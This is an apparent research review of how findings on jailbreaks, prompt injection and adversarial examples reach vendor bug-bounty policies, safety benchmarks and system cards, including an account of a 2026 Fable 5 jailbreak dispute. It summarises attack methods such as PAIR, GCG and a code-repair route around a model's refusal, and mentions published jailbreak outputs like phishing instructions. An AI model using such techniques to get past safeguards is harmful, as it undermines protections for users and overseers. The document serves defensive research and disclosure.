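| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
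| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages cover only the vendors whose policies take a position, 14 of 264 for prompt injection and 11 for jailbreaks. If two of the eight companies that exclude jailbreaks began accepting them, the share accepting them would rise from 27% to 45%, so the order of the rows is more informative than the exact figures. Companies readily accept reports of flaws that expose data or let someone copy their model, but are much less willing to accept reports about what a model writes.

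The researchers sorted the vendors into three groups. The 46 "proactive" vendors tell researchers how to report AI flaws, though eight of them, including OpenAI and GitHub, send these reports to a separate channel that pays nothing. The 115 "silent" vendors have a way to report flaws but have not updated their policies for AI. The remaining 103 are labeled "restrictive", although only seven of them explicitly refuse AI reports and the other 96 have no reporting channel.

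Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still accept reports of AI vulnerabilities. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, is one such vendor, and it has fixed a prompt-injection flaw that let an attacker run code. Another 49 of these vendors use outside bounty platforms whose forms include AI categories. A researcher can send these companies a report but can't tell beforehand whether they will accept it.

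Policies that mention AI are also clearer in other ways. Of these policies, 67% include a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others, and 65% give a timetable for responding, compared with 31%. Mentioning AI probably doesn't cause these differences, since companies with well-developed policies are more likely to have updated them for AI.

Only 33 bounty programmes publish what they pay for AI flaws. Of these, twenty use the same scale as for other flaws, nine generally pay more and four pay less. None of the 33 pays more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional flaw.

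### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Google gives two reasons for excluding jailbreaks. The first is that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it. Security teams usually ask whether an attacker can harm somebody else, for example by reading another customer's files. Prompt injection meets that test because the attacker makes the model act against its user. This difference between prompt injection and jailbreaks could explain much of the gap between 71% and 27%.

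Google's second reason is that fully preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. OpenAI similarly argues that flaws in a model's behaviour don't suit a bounty because engineers can't fix them one at a time. A company that paid for every new wording of a jailbreak could keep paying for the same weakness indefinitely. Other vendors exclude AI reports because the model is behaving as expected (seven vendors), because the report shows too little impact (eight), or because they can't reproduce the result (five).

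These are good reasons for a travel site to exclude jailbreaks from its bug bounty. They are weaker for a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, because the victim may have no connection to the conversation. A report can also be useful even if nobody can repair the flaw, since the company could use it to improve its monitoring or restrict what the model can access.

Anthropic expanded its bounty to cover weaknesses in its safeguards because it expects them to improve with attention. Other companies may study jailbreaks internally or hire private testers, so leaving jailbreaks out of a public bounty doesn't show that they ignore the problem. The unpaid channels are harder to assess because nobody outside the companies knows who reads those reports or how many lead to changes.

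### How far policies lag behind research

The same researchers compared the policies with security papers and reported AI incidents, and concluded that companies' efforts to address AI flaws lagged behind both. The clearest example is model extraction. Researchers published the first academic attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

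The lag seems to have been much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which became widely known in late 2022 and 2023. Seven companies made AI-related changes to their policies in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 by August 2025. Many of these changes defined which products researchers could test, and some added exclusions. The first policy change to mention AI, made by Tripadvisor in December 2018, excluded the company's AI product.

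According to the analysis, the software company Asana accepted prompt-injection reports in 2020, though one passage gives the month as March and another as June. The date is doubtful because Willison did not name the attack "prompt injection" until September 2022, and it may come from an error in the archived pages. Without it, there is no evidence that any vendor's policy covered prompt injection before the attack became public.

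The researchers collected 359 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at the four main security conferences. They removed papers about usability and about using AI to detect attacks or find software flaws, which left 260 for their headline comparison. The number of incidents is 320 in the summary but 319 in the results.

According to the analysis, 70% of AI mentions in policies date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 46% of the papers and 45% of the incidents. These figures are weak evidence that policies came later, because the periods covered differ. The papers cover only 2020 to 2024, so 40% would fall in the last two years even if researchers had published the same number every year, and the collection can't show how much earlier the research began. The histories of individual attacks, such as model extraction, are better evidence of a lag.

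A policy date is also an imperfect measure of when a company acted. OpenAI could have trained a model to resist prompt injection without changing its disclosure rules, and a company might accept a report under general wording about data leaks. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't observe private bounties or internal testing. The dates don't show whether a paper caused a policy to change, since a company may have reacted to an incident or copied a competitor.

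Vendors' policies cover problems closer to those in security papers than to those in reported incidents. More than half of the papers deal with adversarial examples, data poisoning or model extraction, and the policies also concentrate on technical flaws. Model theft and adversarial examples each account for less than 10% of the incidents, while discrimination, toxic content and misinformation make up 41%. Only 5% of vendors accept reports about these latter problems. Part of the mismatch arises because the incident data came mainly from news coverage. Journalists can easily see an offensive chatbot reply, but they may not hear about a stolen model because the company itself may never learn that someone copied it.

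### What practitioners say about attack research

Some developers have a reasonable excuse for not acting on attack papers because the attacks wouldn't work on their systems. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues made this criticism of academic attacks in the title of a 2023 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Many academic attacks use gradients, which require detailed access to a model, but real attackers can often succeed with simpler methods.

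Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) tested the criticism in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* by surveying 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked how much access outsiders had to the respondents' training data, models and outputs, and compared the answers with the access needed for six well-studied attacks, including data poisoning, adversarial examples and model theft.

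All six attacks were relevant to at least some of the systems, but researchers often assumed attackers had more access than they would in practice. Many poisoning attacks need to alter a larger share of the training data than an outsider could reach. Attacks that repeatedly query a model often need more queries than a company would allow. Grosse and colleagues still concluded that companies need defences, because some versions of these attacks need much less access.

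Respondents who knew more about AI security did not report different levels of outside access to their systems. If learning about attacks led companies to restrict access, one would expect a difference. But business needs may determine access, and a one-time survey can't show whether anyone changed a system after reading about an attack.

The survey is also less informative about jailbreaks. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, professional contacts and online AI communities, and excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. A jailbreak usually requires only the access every customer has, so the complaint about unrealistic access applies much less to it.

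### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict two commercial AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both are built on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work and released Fable to the public with stronger safeguards.

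Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

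On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night. Willison, who had a script sending Fable a request every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm Eastern time.

#### What Amazon had found

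Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who runs Luta Security. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work and argued that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

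Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day of the order, described the flaws as few, minor and previously known. It argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

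SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a jailbreak claim that a hacker made shortly after the launch. This claim is separate from Amazon's report, which appeared at about the same time.

#### What the two sides dispute

The government and Anthropic disagree about how seriously the company took the warning. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

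Accounts of 12 June also conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 pm call to take both models down within 90 minutes and was given no details of the threat. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and had heard no objection.

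They also used different standards of severity. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it added to the abilities people could already get from other models, and its tests suggest that it added very little. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were below the level of Mythos. On that view, any way around the safeguards could be alarming because of what else it might unlock.

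The evidence published so far favours Anthropic on the narrow question of what Amazon's method achieved, but it comes from Anthropic and from Moussouris, an expert whom Anthropic chose and who said the company wasn't paying her. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the controls, according to CyberScoop, but Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

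The jailbreak may not have been the only cause of the order. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told them the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

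#### How the dispute ended

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners" on 26 June (Fortune, 2026). These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The controls on Mythos and Fable ended on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to screen requests and answers. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but this figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how the classifier would perform under adaptive evaluation. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, though the company didn't say how many. This partly supports Moussouris's objection, since stopping the technique also hindered legitimate work. In a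 later article, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" for blocking defenders.

Amazon's finding clearly reached the fourth level of uptake, change, because Anthropic gave the report as its reason for the new classifier. But an export order had taken Anthropic's best models off the market, which does not normally happen after a vulnerability report. The order came only three days after Fable's release, too soon to tell what Anthropic would have done if Amazon had kept the matter private. Few researchers could reach the Treasury secretary by phone, so the case is also poor evidence of how companies treat reports from less influential people.

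### A common scale for jailbreaks

Conventional security has a widely used scale for rating the severity of software flaws, but the AI industry had no equivalent for jailbreaks. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft that Anthropic published scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
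- **Breadth:** how many different targets or harmful tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The combined score gives a level from 0 to 4. Assessors may raise the level if they think the score understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and give the jailbreak a 0.

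The score therefore depends heavily on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that found Log4Shell before anyone else would have scored high, but it would score 0 today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would probably also score 0, but an official who rejected the comparison with other models would reject that score too.

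The discoverability criterion gives the lowest score to a technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret and the highest to one that is already public. This is a sensible measure of immediate danger, but it weakens the incentive to report privately, because the company could give the flaw a lower priority than if the details had leaked.

Anthropic has also opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and plans to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for testing. These commitments are stronger than those most of the 264 vendors had made by 2025, though they cover only one kind of harm. The draft scale could help companies explain findings to each other, but it doesn't require them to pass on reports.

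### Outside evaluators

Researchers can avoid some difficulties of outside reporting if a company lets them test a model before release, when it is easier to change. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents this testing as a way to check safety claims and protect against blind spots. The question is how much the company lets evaluators see and what it lets them publish.

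In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited text of their reasoning. METR also states that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

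METR had less freedom when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Readers can't rule out that OpenAI asked for changes.

An evaluator with access to internal models could read about an attack in a security paper, try it on a model before release, and check whether a fix works. How often this happens is unknown, and METR's pilot dealt with misalignment, not outside attackers. A multimedia researcher with a new image attack would still have to persuade an evaluator to test it or use the public reporting channel.

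## Do benchmarks carry findings across communities and into developers' tests?

A benchmark is a shared test that lets researchers compare AI systems under the same conditions. A benchmark for attacks usually combines four things that attack papers publish separately or leave out: a list of harmful requests or tasks, working code for several attacks, fixed settings for the models being tested, and a rule for judging whether an attack succeeded. A team can then try an attack on its own model without reading the paper that introduced it.

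Benchmarks could carry findings between communities, and citation counts would miss part of this. A team that uses a benchmark to run ten attacks may cite only the benchmark, not the papers that introduced the attacks.

### Three benchmarks and the origins of their attacks

HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AgentDojo all appeared in the first half of 2024. The first two test jailbreaks, and AgentDojo tests prompt injection against agents.

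| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Center for AI Safety and several universities | University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL and others | ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs |
| Contents | 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them involving an image | 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, with harmless counterparts | 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases |
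| Main judge of success | A classifier trained for the purpose | A general language model | Programs that check what the agent did |

HarmBench came with 18 attack methods and results for 33 models and defences. Its methods include GCG and the 2019 trigger-phrase search, as well as AutoPrompt, which links the two. It also uses jailbreak prompts from the study of online communities that Xinyue Shen and colleagues later presented at ACM CCS. For models that accept pictures, it adds altered images and patches, which computer vision researchers had used for years.

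Alignment-focused researchers were using the prompts from Shen's study by February 2024, about six months after the preprint. That was before Schaeffer's team cited the study in passing in July 2024, and using the prompts is a greater degree of uptake than a passing citation.

JailbreakBench draws heavily on computer vision research. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), by one of the benchmark's creators, begins with altered images that fool classifiers and ends with jailbreaks of language models. Several other creators had earlier built RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by their resistance to attack, and JailbreakBench introduced a similar ranking for language models.

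The JailbreakBench collection covers five attacks, including GCG, popular templates from the website jailbreakchat.com, a random search for effective wording, and PAIR. In PAIR, one language model writes jailbreaks for a second model and revises them after each reply. Robey reports that PAIR takes an average of 34 seconds and about $0.03 to find a successful jailbreak. GCG needs specialised hardware and access to the model's internal values, so another community can more easily adopt a cheap attack like PAIR that works through an ordinary chat interface.

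The conflicting results on image jailbreaks showed that using the same judge matters as much as using the same attacks. To choose a judge, Robey's team compared the verdicts of six automated judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. JailbreakBench then used one judge, the open model Llama-3-70B, for every attack.

AgentDojo places an agent in a simulated office, chat service, bank or travel agency that contains prompt injections. Programs check whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal and whether it finished the user's task. The second check is necessary because an agent that refuses to do anything would resist every attack. One of the attacks comes from a paper Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro presented at the NeurIPS 2022 safety workshop. Users can add their own attacks and defences.

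All three benchmarks combine findings from more than one community. But people who already worked in two fields did much of this, so the benchmarks may have expanded existing contacts more than they created new ones. Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr worked on both AgentDojo and JailbreakBench.

The attacks a benchmark includes also depend on when it was released. The white-box multimodal jailbreak from ACM Multimedia appeared as a preprint in May 2024, after HarmBench and JailbreakBench, so users of those benchmarks will not encounter it unless someone adds it later.

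### How many benchmarks work?

In March 2026, Chu and colleagues published the first systematic study of whether safety benchmarks run and which ones researchers adopt. They looked for every benchmark on jailbreaks, prompt injection or hallucination released between 30 November 2022 and 1 November 2024, and found 31. They compared these with 382 other papers on the same subjects from four curated reading lists.

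Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently tried to run each benchmark's example code. They had a server with four high-end graphics processors and gave up on any code that still did not run after four hours of setup and debugging. When their results differed, the better one counted. The counts below follow from the percentages Chu and colleagues report.

| Subject | Benchmark papers | Code ran | Code ran without changes |
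|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| All | 31 | 21 (68%) | 12 (39%) |

The 39% is a share of all 31 papers, but seven of them had no code to run, because four had no usable public repository and three had released only data or other materials. Of the 24 with code, 12 ran unchanged, nine ran after repairs, and three did not run at all. Chu and colleagues write at one point that 61% of benchmark repositories need changes before they can run, but that figure includes the seven papers without code.

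Hallucination is usually an ordinary error that needs no attacker, so the 13 hallucination benchmarks are weak evidence of how attacks spread. Leaving them out gives the same result, since seven of the 18 jailbreak and prompt-injection benchmarks (39%) were run without changes.

The most common faults were mismatched software versions and file paths that existed only on the original author's computer. Even the working benchmarks took about two hours on average to debug and run. Only 16% of the papers came with flawless installation instructions. Researchers new to language models would probably need longer than the two testers did, so these faults matter most when people from another community try to use a benchmark.

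Benchmarks are easier to reuse than most research. Public repositories were available for 87% of the benchmark papers, compared with 44% of the other papers. The benchmark code was also updated more often.

Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement in the code over time. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because they divided 30 benchmarks into four half-year periods, and one period had only two benchmarks and another only three.

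### Which benchmarks do researchers adopt?

No record exists of which teams run which benchmarks, so Chu and colleagues used citations and GitHub stars to estimate use. A star is a user's public bookmark for code. The study's main measure was citation density, the number of citations per day since release, excluding self-citations.

Benchmark papers whose best-known author was more prominent tended to have higher citation density. The measure of prominence was the highest h-index among a paper's authors. An author with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each. The rank correlation between this h-index and citation density was 0.71, where 1 means that both rank the papers in the same order and 0 means no relationship. With only 31 papers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.85, but even 0.5 is substantial.

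Benchmarks whose code ran also had a significantly higher citation density than those with no accessible code (*p* = 0.004). The same was true of the smaller group whose code ran without changes (*p* = 0.005), but benchmarks whose code needed changes did not differ significantly from those with no accessible code.

The study found that benchmarks with working code get more citations than benchmarks without it. It found no significant difference between code that ran at once and code that needed repair, so it did not establish that broken code reduces a benchmark's citations.

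Chu and colleagues found no significant correlation between code quality and adoption. They measured code quality with automated tools that check programming style, complexity and ease of maintenance. But they had at most 27 repositories, so a correlation below about 0.38 would not have been significant even before correcting for multiple tests. The study could therefore have missed a modest preference for well-written code.

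#### Benchmarks compared with other papers

Benchmarks had more GitHub stars than other papers with public code, with a Cliff's delta of 0.347. Cliff's delta here is the chance that a randomly chosen benchmark has more stars than a randomly chosen other paper, minus the chance that it has fewer. If there were no ties, the benchmark would have more stars in about 67% of such pairs.

The benchmark paper would have the higher citation density in about 56% of comparisons and would be cited by more scientific fields in about 53%. Neither result was statistically significant. The other papers had higher average citation figures, presumably because a few famous attack papers raised them.

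These results suggest that benchmarks spread mainly as tools. Starring a repository indicates that a programmer noticed the code and wanted to find it again. This is closer to use than a citation is, though people can star a repository and never run the code.

The result on fields does not show whether benchmarks connect research communities, because the count covers broad scientific fields, such as computer science and medicine. A jailbreak benchmark could spread from security researchers to vision and alignment researchers, gain hundreds of users, and still count as having reached one field. Detecting that spread would require labelling the citing papers by venue or community.

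### Why the correlations do not show a cause

A benchmark may get more attention because its author is well known. But prominent researchers may also make better benchmarks, choose more important problems, or have students and funding to support the people who use their work. Chu and colleagues found no significant link between an author's prominence and the quality of the code, which counts against the idea that prominent researchers' benchmarks get more attention because their code is better. They had no measure of a benchmark's scientific quality, so they could not separate its effect from that of reputation.

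Popularity could also lead to working code, rather than the other way around, because a popular benchmark has more users to report faults and its authors have more reason to fix them. If this were the main explanation, frequently updated repositories would probably have more citations, but the study found no significant correlation between the two.

An experiment could give a clearer answer. Volunteers could repair a random half of a large set of broken benchmarks and compare how many new users each half gained over the next year. The 12 broken benchmarks in this study would be too few.

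A good test from an unknown team in a small field may go unused. A correlation of 0.71 is consistent with this but does not show how often it happens, because nobody has independently rated the neglected benchmarks.

### What the companies' own documents show

System cards can show whether outside tests have reached developers. The comparison below is based on a reading of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The first two date from September 2026. All three companies have since released newer models, and their practice may have changed.

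| Company and test | Source of the test material |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, prompt injection | Public attack competitions run by the security company Gray Swan |
| OpenAI, fixed set of jailbreaks | OpenAI's own attacker models |
| OpenAI, jailbreaks over several turns | Attackers developed from OpenAI's internal testing |
| OpenAI, prompt injection | OpenAI's own attacker model, plus a test with Gray Swan |
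| OpenAI, image input | Forbidden requests that combine text and pictures, from an earlier OpenAI test |
| Google DeepMind, content safety | Internal automated tests |

#### The outside test that two companies share

Gray Swan's benchmark is the clearest case of a developer's tests including attacks written by outsiders. The company built it with AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Members of the public write prompt injections against leading models in Gray Swan's competitions. The company removed duplicates and selected 1,804 attacks that worked on several models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses software tools or operates a computer through its screen. They are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money.

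Anthropic reports how often at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The test conditions were not identical. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers on, and 23% of Fable 5.1's runs passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a classifier intervened. Opus 4.8 was about as resistant as Fable 5.1, so the switching probably does not explain Fable 5.1's low rate. Anthropic understands that the other companies' models ran through their public services, which may have extra safeguards.

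The card also cites Dziemian and colleagues' research paper on the competition. Readers can therefore trace this test to its source, which is unusual for a system card.

Three of the researchers behind the earlier GCG attack, Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, founded Gray Swan. As with Eric Wallace's move to OpenAI, knowledge of attacks spread through people as well as papers.

#### Tests that the companies build themselves

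OpenAI used to rely more visibly on academic work. Its 2024 system card for o1 included StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak benchmark. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a fixed set of jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models, including OpenAI's own GPT-Red, wrote them to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to train Astra, so these prompts test whether Astra resists attacks beyond those it learned from.

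A second OpenAI test uses attackers that read the model's answers and adjust their approach over several turns. OpenAI reports the results by the number of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists every one. VentureBeat had noted that the earlier GPT-5.2 lacked comparable figures. When the company Promptfoo tested that model, jailbreak success rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns. It is unclear from the card whether OpenAI added the new measure because of outside results like this one or for its own reasons.

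OpenAI's image test combines pictures with requests that the model should refuse, then checks whether the answer is safe. It does not include pictures altered to attack the model, which are the subject of much vision and multimedia research. OpenAI's sections on image input and jailbreaks do not mention audio either. Anthropic's card has separate headings for prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use, but none for audio or altered images. The companies may run such tests without publishing them.

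Google DeepMind publishes less detail in its card. It gives safety results as percentage changes in performance and states that they come from automated evaluations, not from human evaluators or red-teaming. However, Google DeepMind (2025) describes an internal system that constantly attacks Gemini with prompt injections, and VentureBeat lists the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode among Google's outside testers.

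These documents show that developers test for the types of attack that academic researchers study, but they rarely show whether a particular finding reached the developer. A contestant in a Gray Swan competition may have learned a technique from a USENIX paper, and GPT-Red may have rediscovered one that researchers published years ago. The system card would not contain a citation in either case.

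Developers who build their own tests can aim the attacks at their newest model, keep the prompts out of its training data and replace those that stop working. But outsiders then cannot check whether the tests include a published attack.

### Fixed tests go out of date

A test stops being useful for comparing models once nearly all of them pass. OpenAI has dropped two prompt-injection tests that appeared in earlier system cards because recent models scored near the maximum, and Astra now scores 99.99% on OpenAI's tests of whether a user can override higher-ranking instructions. A later model could improve greatly without visibly changing that score. A fixed test also cannot replace adaptive evaluation, in which testers adjust their attacks to the model.

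The choice of attacks can make a new model look better than an old one. OpenAI selected its fixed jailbreaks because they could defeat earlier models, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were bound to do badly on them, as OpenAI acknowledges. Part of Astra's lead over those models therefore comes from how OpenAI built the test.

Gray Swan's benchmark has the same problem, since models that contestants attacked tend to do worse on the resulting prompts. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions. Gray Swan also runs new competitions regularly. Dropping some older models from the report let Anthropic add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Regular updates keep the test useful, but results from different editions are no longer directly comparable.

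A score can also rise because a model has become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this by comparing safety scores with a general capability score. They put models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a table *B*, with one row per model and each column rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The capability score of model *i* is

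capability*ᵢ* = (*B* · PC₁)*ᵢ*

where PC₁ is the weighting of the tests along which the models differ most. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' results on each safety benchmark.

MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers in conversation match human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7%. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. By this measure, MT-Bench resembles a capability test, although researchers often use it to assess alignment. MT-Bench contains no attacks, so the result does not show that jailbreak benchmarks have the same problem. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would have it, and recommend that makers of new safety benchmarks report the correlation.

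### Local repairs make results harder to compare

If every team has to repair a benchmark before using it, teams that report results on the same benchmark may have run different tests. In an example from Chu and colleagues, 21 of the 27 repositories use OpenAI's software library, and version 1.0 of that library changed the commands for calling a model. Four repositories used the old commands without stating which version they needed. Two others mixed old and new commands, so neither would work with any single version.

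One of the two testers repaired these repositories by following OpenAI's guide to rewrite the calls, while the other added code that translated between versions or altered the library itself. Both got the benchmarks running, but Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the repairs led to different scores, so the size of the problem is unknown. They mention users' reports that different versions of the library can produce noticeably different answers to the same prompt.

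Benchmark makers could prevent much of this by stating exact software versions or supplying a container, a package that includes the program and everything it needs to run. Only one of the repositories offered a container. Researchers could also publish their repairs alongside their results.

### Harmful content in public repositories

Benchmarks can also spread the harmful material that attacks produce. Chu and colleagues found 1,803 responses to jailbreak attempts in JailbreakBench's public repository. They came from five attacks on four models: Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The repository marked 940 of them (52%) as successful jailbreaks, including defamatory articles and instructions for phishing.

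The files were in plain text, with no access controls or warning about responsible use. The JailbreakBench paper discusses the ethical issues, but someone who goes straight to the repository would not see this. Only 6% of the 31 benchmarks had ethical guidance in their repositories, and none of the six on prompt injection did.

The actual harm is hard to estimate. The responses come from older models, and much of their content may be available elsewhere. The repository had 68 stars and eight copies made through GitHub, but neither number shows how many people read the files or what they did with them.

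Publishing the responses also lets other researchers check whether the judge scored each one correctly, which they could not do for many earlier attack papers. Chu and colleagues recommend prominent warnings and guidelines for responsible use, which would inform careful users but not stop anyone else. Releasing the scores openly and the harmful responses only on request would give more protection, though researchers in other fields who want to check the results would have to request the responses first.

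## What is lost when a finding does not spread?

When a finding does not spread, other researchers can lose years rediscovering it or publishing defences that a known test would have broken. They may also lose nothing, because they had already learned the same thing elsewhere or because nobody would try the attack on their systems. The history of adversarial examples includes both outcomes.

### A decade of work before the vision papers

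Security researchers have studied adversarial examples since 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few changes to an email could get it past a spam filter while leaving it readable. NeurIPS hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007. Yet many papers date the research from 2013 or 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a picture could mislead a neural network. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls this later start date the primary misconception about the field.

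Security researchers also learned early that a weak test can mislead. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their attack succeeded half the time against a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a file. It succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files against a more complex, nonlinear classifier, and they suggested that the complexity itself protected it.

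Battista Biggio suspected that the attack just didn't suit nonlinear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov joined Biggio, Corona and others to test this idea. Their paper, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, reported in September 2013 that an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers did fool them. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov used the new method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

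Szegedy's team was trying to interpret what neural networks had learned when it independently found a similar attack, a few months after Biggio's. The team had expected that only visible changes to a picture would change a network's answer. Biggio's 2013 security paper had already covered neural networks, so even a history limited to attacks on them should not begin with Szegedy's paper.

Biggio and colleagues have since regained some of that credit. The machine-learning conference ICML gave its 2022 Test of Time award to their 2012 paper on data poisoning. Researchers from both lines of work, including Biggio and Carlini, have also jointly written the summary of a seminar on machine-learning security at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre.

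#### Did the late connection cost anything else?

Biggio and Roli describe several ideas that neural network researchers rediscovered. The most serious case may be defensive distillation, a training method that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2016 to make neural networks harder to fool. By 2017, Papernot's team and Carlini and Wagner had each published attacks that defeated it. Biggio and Roli say Papernot's attack relied on essentially the same idea as one in the 2013 paper, which was to develop an attack on a substitute model and then use it on the real one.

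If the designers had tried that idea first, they might have avoided about a year of misplaced confidence. But Papernot's team published at security conferences, so a divide between security and computer vision researchers can't fully explain the oversight. The publication dates also don't show what the team had read.

A second cost came from the way researchers measured robustness. Szegedy's team wanted to know how sensitive neural networks were, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter the answer:

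min *d*(*x*, *x*′) such that *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the original input, *x*′ is the altered one, *d* is the distance between them and *f* is the classifier's answer. Many later researchers concluded that an adversarial example ought to be as small a change as possible. Real attackers have no reason to stop there. Biggio and Roli recommend setting a limit on the change and finding the input that makes the classifier most confident in a wrong answer:

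max [*s*(wrong class, *x*′) − *s*(true class, *x*′)] such that *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*ₘₐₓ

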